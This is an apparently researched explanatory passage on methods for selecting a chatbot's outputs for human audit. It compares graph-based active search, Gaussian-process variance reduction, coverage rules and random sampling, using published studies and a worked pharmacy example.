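Searching for failures may not help much with predicting them. *Cool Graphs* (2026), a physics study, searched for graphs that could describe tiny quantum refrigerators. Two versions of the search found over four times as many suitable graphs as random selection did. But a classifier trained on the results was no better than one trained on random picks.

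*Active search*, as Garnett and colleagues proposed it, aims to find as many failures as possible. When only one audit is left, the best choice is the output most likely to fail. Before then, an output less likely to fail can be a better choice because of what its result would reveal about the others.

Suppose the pharmacy has two audits left. Several unrelated answers each have a 30% chance of failing. A refund answer has a 25% chance, but if it fails, a near-copy has a 90% chance of failing too. Auditing two unrelated answers finds 0.6 failures on average. Auditing the refund answer first finds 0.25 on average. The second audit then goes to the near-copy if the refund answer failed and to an unrelated answer if it didn't, which adds 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45, for a total of 0.7.

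The near-copy became more valuable to audit after the first failure, so audits no longer have diminishing returns. *Adaptive Frontier Exploration on Graphs with Applications to Network-Based Disease Testing* (2025) points out the same effect in testing contacts of infected people. The 63% guarantee for greedy variance reduction therefore doesn't carry over to the number of failures found.

Planning every step ahead is impractical because the computation grows exponentially with the number of audits left. In *Active Search on Graphs*, Wang, Garnett and Schneider (2013) instead scored each item by its current prediction plus a term for the effect its label could have. In their tests, choosing items by this score worked better than looking a few steps ahead.

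### Adding Σ-optimality to the search

Some search methods use an output's predicted standard deviation as the extra term, which on a graph draws them towards outliers. Ma, Huang and Schneider (2015), in *Active Search and Bandits on Graphs Using Sigma-Optimality*, replaced it with the square root of the Σ-optimality score. Their rule picks the output with the highest value of

h_v + κ × Σ_t c_vt / √(c_vv + s²),

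where h_v is the predicted chance that output v fails, s² is the verdict noise, and κ sets how much the search explores.

In the earlier example with one approved answer, the isolated parking answer had a variance of 10, and the central refund answer had a variance of 1 and influenced five others. Both have a prediction of 0. With no noise and κ = 0.1, a rule based on the standard deviation scores the parking answer 0.32 and the refund answer 0.1. The new rule scores them 0.32 and 0.6, so the refund answer ranks higher. Another answer with a 90% chance of failing, a variance of 0.5 and no influence on others would score 0.97 and rank first. If κ is raised to 0.2, the refund answer ranks above it, with a score of 1.2 against 1.04.

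The three researchers tested the rule on four networks, starting each run from one known target:

| Network | Items | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Populated places on Wikipedia | 5,000 | 725 administrative regions |
| Computer science papers | 14,117 | 1,844 papers from one conference |
| Wikipedia pages on programming languages | 5,271 | 202 pages on object-oriented programming |
| Enron emails | 20,112 | 803 emails about the company's collapse |

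The new rules clearly did best on the places, where the targets were spread over groups of different sizes. On the programming pages, all the search methods did equally well, because most targets were in one large group and finding them took little exploration. On the emails, a version that caps the exploration term was more stable across starting points than the competing methods. If most of the pharmacy's failures came from one wrong refund deadline, a search there could also do without the exploration term.

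But on the first three networks, the reported curves for the new rules average the best 15% of the settings tried, and finding those settings requires knowing where the targets are. The rules' theoretical guarantee is also weak. It limits how far a search can fall behind a perfect one, but the limit grows with k√T, where T is the number of audits and k is the cap, which was at least 200 in the tests. For 400 audits, k√T is at least 4,000, or ten times the number of audits, so the guarantee is of no use to the pharmacy. It also covers only modified versions of the rule, because the researchers withdrew their proofs for the plain version after finding that the proofs relied on an incorrect argument.

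### Working outwards from known failures

SYNAPSE-G, the method from Tavakkol and colleagues that found comments about transgender people, searches mainly around known failures. Its first examples are artificial, so it can begin before anyone has found a real case. To find about 100 new cases per round, it sets the number of checks to 100 divided by the previous round's success rate. If half the checks in one round were hits, the next round has 200 checks.

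Tavakkol and colleagues also analysed whether the starting examples, or *seeds*, should be close together or far apart. Their simplified model has these assumptions:

- Every item has d neighbours, no two seeds are neighbours, and no item is next to more than two seeds.
- A share p of the seeds are true cases.
- An item next to one true seed is a case with probability q₁, and an item next to two is a case with probability q₂.
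- Reviewers check all the seeds and every neighbour of a true seed.

Let h be the number of distinct items in the neighbourhoods of the true seeds, including those seeds, divided by the number of true seeds. The proposition gives the expected share of checks that find a case:

(2q₁ − q₂) + [1 + q₂(d + 1/p) − q₁(d + 2/p)] / [(1 − p)/p + h].

Suppose every seed is a true case, d is 10, q₁ is 0.3 and q₂ is 0.51. If no neighbourhoods overlap, h is 11 and reviewers find 4 cases per seed, so the success rate (the share of checks that find a case) is 36%. If neighbourhoods overlap so that h is 8, reviewers find only 3.7 cases per seed, but the success rate rises to 47%. Spreading the seeds out therefore finds more cases in total but lowers the success rate. When very few seeds are true cases (less than 3% in this example), spreading them out raises the success rate as well.

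The model would not fit the pharmacy's 60 refund answers. Each is close to all the others, so any two known failures among them would be neighbours, which the model rules out. The useful quantity is q₁, which the pharmacy can measure by auditing the neighbours of known failures. If q₁ is no higher than the overall failure rate, expanding from known failures is no better than reading answers at random.

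In the search for comments, checking 5% of the collection with SYNAPSE-G found 40.8% of the cases. A rival method trained a simple classifier on the labels so far and checked the comments it rated most likely to be cases. The classifier had to score 8,000 comments in each round to match SYNAPSE-G, and it found more cases when the limit on scoring was very high or removed. Such a limit matters to a company with billions of posts, but a classifier this simple can score the pharmacy's 10,000 answers almost instantly, so the pharmacy might do better without the graph.

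On a set of film reviews where one in ten was a target, label propagation did much better than checking only the direct neighbours of known targets. Checking neighbours soon stopped turning up new targets. Label propagation could reach further through the graph and also used the labels of reviews that weren't targets.

### Harm and undiscovered failures

A list of failures is most useful if the worst ones come first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order of review should depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong, how much harm it could do, whether a reviewer can do anything about it and how long the review takes. By that standard, an answer with a 5% chance of giving a child an adult dose could come before a refund answer that is almost certainly wrong. On the paper's benchmark, when people reviewed 20% of the outputs, a score combining these factors reduced exposure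 to wrong answers about as much as a score based on risk alone. The combined score did better on a second measure, but that result depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error people could act on.

The pool contains only one answer to each question, so it may miss failures that would appear if the chatbot answered again. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a few attempts and the similarities between prompts to decide which prompts to try again. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure by generating many answers and repeatedly shifting effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in that failure. Both approaches examine what the chatbot could produce, so the lawyer can't use them to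 find out which customers have already received a dangerous answer.

When a search of the existing pool stops finding failures, there may still be some that its earlier audits didn't point to. If the pharmacy uses 300 audits for the search, it can use the other 100 to check a random sample of the remaining 9,700 answers. Even if all 100 pass, up to about 3% of the remaining answers, or about 290, could still be failures at the usual 95% confidence level. The pharmacy therefore couldn't tell the lawyer that its list was complete.

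## Do graph-based choices beat random and simpler ones on model outputs?

No published experiment seems to have used a Gaussian field, or any other method that spreads verdicts along a similarity graph, to choose AI outputs for people to audit. Researchers have tested graph-based selection rules on citation networks and images. They have tested other selection rules on AI systems, but mostly with verdicts from a program that compared each answer with a stored correct one.

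### Variance reduction on benchmark questions

The closest test is in *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), where a Google DeepMind system estimated a model's failure rate on a benchmark from its results on a few of the questions. The system used a Gaussian process to predict the other results, and picked the question that would most reduce the variance of the estimated rate. This selection rule is Σ-optimality with noisy verdicts, except that the covariances don't come from a graph Laplacian.

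The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine datasets, with 1% of the questions in each. The correct verdicts already existed, either as fixed answers to questions about mathematics, law and general reasoning, or as people's earlier safety ratings of comments, conversations and images, which the model had to match.

The Gaussian process measured similarity between questions in three ways. The table shows the error in the estimated failure rate, averaged over the nine datasets.

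| Source of the similarities | Random questions | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 9.2 points | 10.6 points |
| Embeddings tuned on earlier results | 5.6 points | 7.3 points |
| Other models' results on the same questions | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |

Counting the failures among random questions, without a Gaussian process, gave an error of 6.7 points. Choosing the questions helped on average only when the similarities came from other models' results. Even then, more than three-quarters of the improvement over counting came from better predictions, which also occurred with random questions.

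With plain text embeddings, the chosen questions did worse than simple counting on seven of the nine datasets. The figures for random questions are averages over five runs, but those for chosen questions are single results, so some of the differences may be luck. Another version, closer to the pharmacy's position, used text embeddings without any earlier results on the benchmark. It beat simple counting on six datasets, but its average error was 7.1 points because it did very badly on one set of safety ratings.

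The pharmacy could ask other chatbots its customers' questions, but someone would then have to grade those answers too. Embedding more than the question may be an easier improvement. Huang and colleagues embedded the model's reasoning separately and blended it with the question's embedding, which lowered the error on six of seven datasets, but joining the two texts before embedding them raised the average error.

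The method looked much better at finding failures. In a fixed pool of questions, 48% of its picks on a reasoning benchmark were failures, compared with 17% of random picks. On a mathematics benchmark, the figures were 30% and 7%. But the failures it found were more alike than those found by random selection. The test compared the method only with random selection, so a simpler rule, such as picking questions that other models had failed, might have done as well.

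### Simpler ways to choose

A graph method should at least beat random audits, which need no features and have no settings to tune. It should also beat other simple rules, or the pharmacy has no reason to build a graph.

One such rule is to sort the outputs into groups and audit an equal number from each. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used it to check an automatic scanner that looks for violations in agents' records. For each benchmark, the researchers aimed to have people grade 25 records that the scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't. They expected this to turn up more violations than a random draw, but still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed cases, so their estimate of how many violations the scanner catches was imprecise. The pharmacy could likewise audit an equal number of answers from each cluster of similar ones.

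A second option is to audit the outputs for which a judge model's confidence is lowest, or on which two models disagree. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system in which two AI agents extract clinical trial results into a table. Reviewing the 15.6% of cells in its disagreement queue raised the table's accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%. Reviewing the same number of random cells raised it to 93.0%, so reviewing the queue corrected about 2.7 times as many errors. But the queue held only 40% of the errors, because both agents can give the same wrong value.

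The rival most like a graph method is spread-out coverage. *Facility location* chooses a set of items A that makes

Σ_i max_{j in A} w_ij

as large as possible, where w_ij is the similarity of items i and j. Each item counts according to its similarity to the closest chosen item. Suppose the 60 refund answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and an answer about parking resembles nothing else. The first refund audit adds 1 + 59 × 0.9 = 54.1 to the total. A second would add only 0.1, while auditing the parking answer would add 1, so the rule moves on. It uses a similarity graph but needs no Gaussian field.

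Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, used this rule to choose from 61,498 questions in 35 benchmarks. They then estimated the overall scores of 18 language models from the chosen questions alone. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true score.

| Rule | 80 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| One question from each k-means cluster | 8.0% | 6.1% |
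| Random | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Farthest question from those already chosen | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| Six Gaussian rules | 6.0% to 23.8% | 4.8% to 18.6% |

The six Gaussian rules treat a similarity matrix as a covariance matrix. Three pick the questions with the greatest joint uncertainty, and three use mutual information, as Krause and colleagues did for temperature sensors. With 80 questions, four of the six did worse than random selection, although they used the same embeddings as facility location. The study didn't test V-optimality or Σ-optimality, but it suggests that a Gaussian model can choose poorly even with good features, and that an analyst should try a simple coverage method first.

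Two details make the test easier than an audit. The embeddings included each question's correct answer or grading instructions, which the pharmacy wouldn't have. Yao and colleagues also prevented questions in different benchmarks from counting as similar, which makes the rule more likely to choose questions from many benchmarks. A version without this restriction still beat random selection, but the main comparison didn't include a random draw that took equal shares from each benchmark.

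### Replaying people's verdicts

The best evidence with human verdicts comes from machine translation. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) tests selection rules on past competitions in which people had already rated the translations. It ranks the translation systems using only the ratings that a rule selects, then compares that ranking with the one based on all the ratings.

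The best rule picked texts on which an automatic metric ranked the systems much as it did over the whole collection. It needed 71% as many texts as random selection to rank the systems equally accurately. A rule that picked the texts on which the systems' translations differed most needed 77%. On a smaller collection of 100 articles summarised by 17 models, the best rule again needed 71%, but another rule needed 99.5%.

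These gains depend on the automatic metric. When Zouhar and colleagues used crude metrics that count matching words or characters, the selection rules based on those metrics did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse. The pharmacy's judge model would fill the same role as the metric, so a poor judge could remove the benefit.

Rating fewer texts may also save less time than the number of texts suggests, because texts that were hard for the systems tended to take people longer to rate. When Zouhar and colleagues limited estimated rating time instead of the number of texts, the best rule scored 94.8% on their measure of ranking accuracy, compared with 93.9% for random selection.

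None of Zouhar and colleagues' main rules used similarity between texts. They scored each text separately, even though two near-copies would reveal less together than two different texts. Zouhar and colleagues tried to account for this in preliminary experiments, but it didn't improve the results. This is mild evidence against using a graph, although ranking several systems is a different task from predicting which of one system's outputs fail.

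A replay like this would test a Gaussian field directly, and it needs only outputs that people have already judged, such as the answers in HealthBench. A program could reveal the verdicts one at a time under each rule and compare the resulting predictions with the remaining verdicts.

### Choosing between models

Another line of research uses a few annotations to find the best of several models. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, developed a method called Select-LLM. It begins with every model's answer to every question and asks for the correct answer to the question q with the lowest value of

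Σ_j Σ_k p_j p_k s(f_j(q), f_k(q)),

where p_j is the current probability that model j is the best, f_j(q) is its answer, and s is the similarity of two answers. Suppose two models are equally likely to be the best. A question that they answer identically scores 1, and a question on which their answers have a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.6, so the program picks the question on which they differ. After each annotation, models whose answers were closer to the correct one become more probable.

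Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets with 156 models, drawing between 200 and 1,000 questions for each run. They compared it with random selection and four other rules. Select-LLM needed between 14.9% and 81.8% fewer annotations than the best alternative on each dataset to identify the best model in every run.

That rival was usually a simple rule that picks the questions on which the models agree least. On six datasets, the simple rule was ahead for up to the first 16% of the questions. The pharmacy's 400 audits cover 4% of its pool, so it might never reach the stage where the more complicated method does better. Early mistakes can also be large. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, Durmazkeser and colleagues compared the rules at the point where Select-LLM identified the best model 70% of the time. In the worst 5% of runs, the model Select-LLM chose scored at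 least 14.4% below the best, compared with 2.4% for random selection.

In *Which LLM to pick?*, Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem when questions arrive one at a time. Their method requests each annotation with a probability that is generally higher when the models' answers vary more and when it is less clear which model is best. On ten datasets, it needed up to 71.67% fewer annotations than the strongest competing method to identify the best model reliably.

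The method saved annotations less consistently when a nearly best model was good enough. To find a model within 2.5% of the best score, it needed 28% more annotations than the strongest competing method on a calculus dataset and 20% more on a set of reading questions. It saved almost no annotations on grammar correction at any tolerance.

In both studies, the verdicts came from comparing outputs with stored reference answers, often by text similarity. Durmazkeser and colleagues say their work doesn't cover human preferences, judge models or noisy feedback. Both methods measure similarity between different models' answers to the same question, while the pharmacy's graph links one chatbot's answers to different questions. The methods could help the pharmacy choose between two chatbots, but they aren't designed to find failures. Turrin and colleagues' formula never triggers an annotation when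 all the models give the same answer, so a mistake that every model makes would go unnoticed.

### Ranking game-playing agents

How an analyst combines results can matter more than how a program selects them. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 algorithms for ranking agents from a series of test results. The study used artificial data on eight agents and 50 tasks, and scores simulated from published results for eight players of 57 Atari games. It included no language-model outputs or human verdicts.

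The simplest algorithm picks tasks and agents at random and averages each agent's scores. On artificial data where the tasks ranked the agents similarly, it tied for the lowest error, 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Atari games, it had the highest error, 0.242. The best algorithm on Atari, with an error of 0.019, also picked games and agents at random, but it used only which agent had beaten which in each game. Games with unusual scores therefore couldn't distort the ranking as they did with plain averaging.

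Choosing tasks helped when the artificial tasks ranked the agents very differently. An algorithm that looked for a small set of tasks to represent those rankings had an error of 0.037, compared with 0.049 for selecting tasks at random and averaging. But only a few of the algorithms adapted their choice of tasks to earlier results. Lanctot and colleagues left expected model change and expected error reduction for future work, so their results don't show whether those rules would beat random selection.

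### When the advantage over random selection disappears

Some advantages of sophisticated selection methods disappear when researchers count the time spent choosing. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, tested 11 ways to choose a smaller set of images for training a model. They compared the methods at eight time budgets on each of two datasets, counting the time for both selection and training. In all 16 cases, the winner was a form of random selection or training on all the images.

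This result concerns training data that already has labels. Computing time matters less in an audit, where the analyst's time is the bigger concern. If building and checking the graph takes eight hours, the same time would be enough for 80 audits, a fifth of the pharmacy's budget. To be worth building, the graph would have to save at least 80 audits, unless the pharmacy could reuse it.

Random selection can also look worse than it is if researchers pair it with a weaker prediction method. In work on shortening AI benchmarks, earlier researchers had proposed random questions combined with ridge regression, a standard statistical method, as a strong baseline. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) instead picked questions whose results were closely related to models' overall scores but not to one another, and used a more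 flexible form of regression. Their method had smaller errors than this baseline except when they had results from very few earlier models.

Their reply supports careful selection, but the flexible regression alone also greatly improved existing methods. A fair test of V-optimality would therefore use the same Gaussian field to make predictions from randomly chosen audits, as Huang and colleagues did with their Gaussian process.

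Reviewers' mistakes are another reason for caution. Al Forhad and Shi found that these mistakes can make chosen items worse than random ones. The tests of Select-LLM and its online counterpart used reference answers as if they were always right, so they may overstate the savings with human reviewers.

### Graphs tuned on the test labels

Some of the older graph studies used the correct labels to choose their settings, which can make a method look better than it would be in an audit. Berberidis and Giannakis did this when they set their cutoff for weak links, and Ma, Huang and Schneider did it when they averaged only their best settings.

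Part of the inflation comes from luck. Suppose an analyst tries 20 versions of a graph, all with a true accuracy of 80%. If chance moves each measured accuracy by about two points, independently of the others, the highest of the 20 will average 83.7%. A method with no settings and the same true accuracy will average 80%, so the graph will seem almost four points better. In practice the gap would usually be smaller, because versions of a graph tested on the same data tend to have similar errors in their measured accuracy.

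The settings may also differ in quality, and the pharmacy wouldn't know which to use. If the 20 versions have true accuracies between 70% and 84%, with an average of 77%, a study that reports the best one will report at least 84%. An analyst who picks a version without any verdicts can expect 77%, which is worse than the rival's 80%. This problem mainly affects comparisons between graph methods and methods that use no graph, because selection rules that all use the same tuned graph share much of the benefit of tuning.

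Newer studies avoid this. Yao and colleagues chose how many links to keep using the results of 12 models, then measured accuracy on the other six, and repeated this with different groups of models. Durmazkeser and colleagues tuned Select-LLM without correct answers, using the average similarity between models' answers instead.

The pharmacy could tune its graph on audits of an earlier version of its chatbot, if it has them and the new version makes similar mistakes. Otherwise it would have to use some of its 400 audits for tuning, and even 100 random audits would probably find too few failures to show which of 20 graphs predicts them best.
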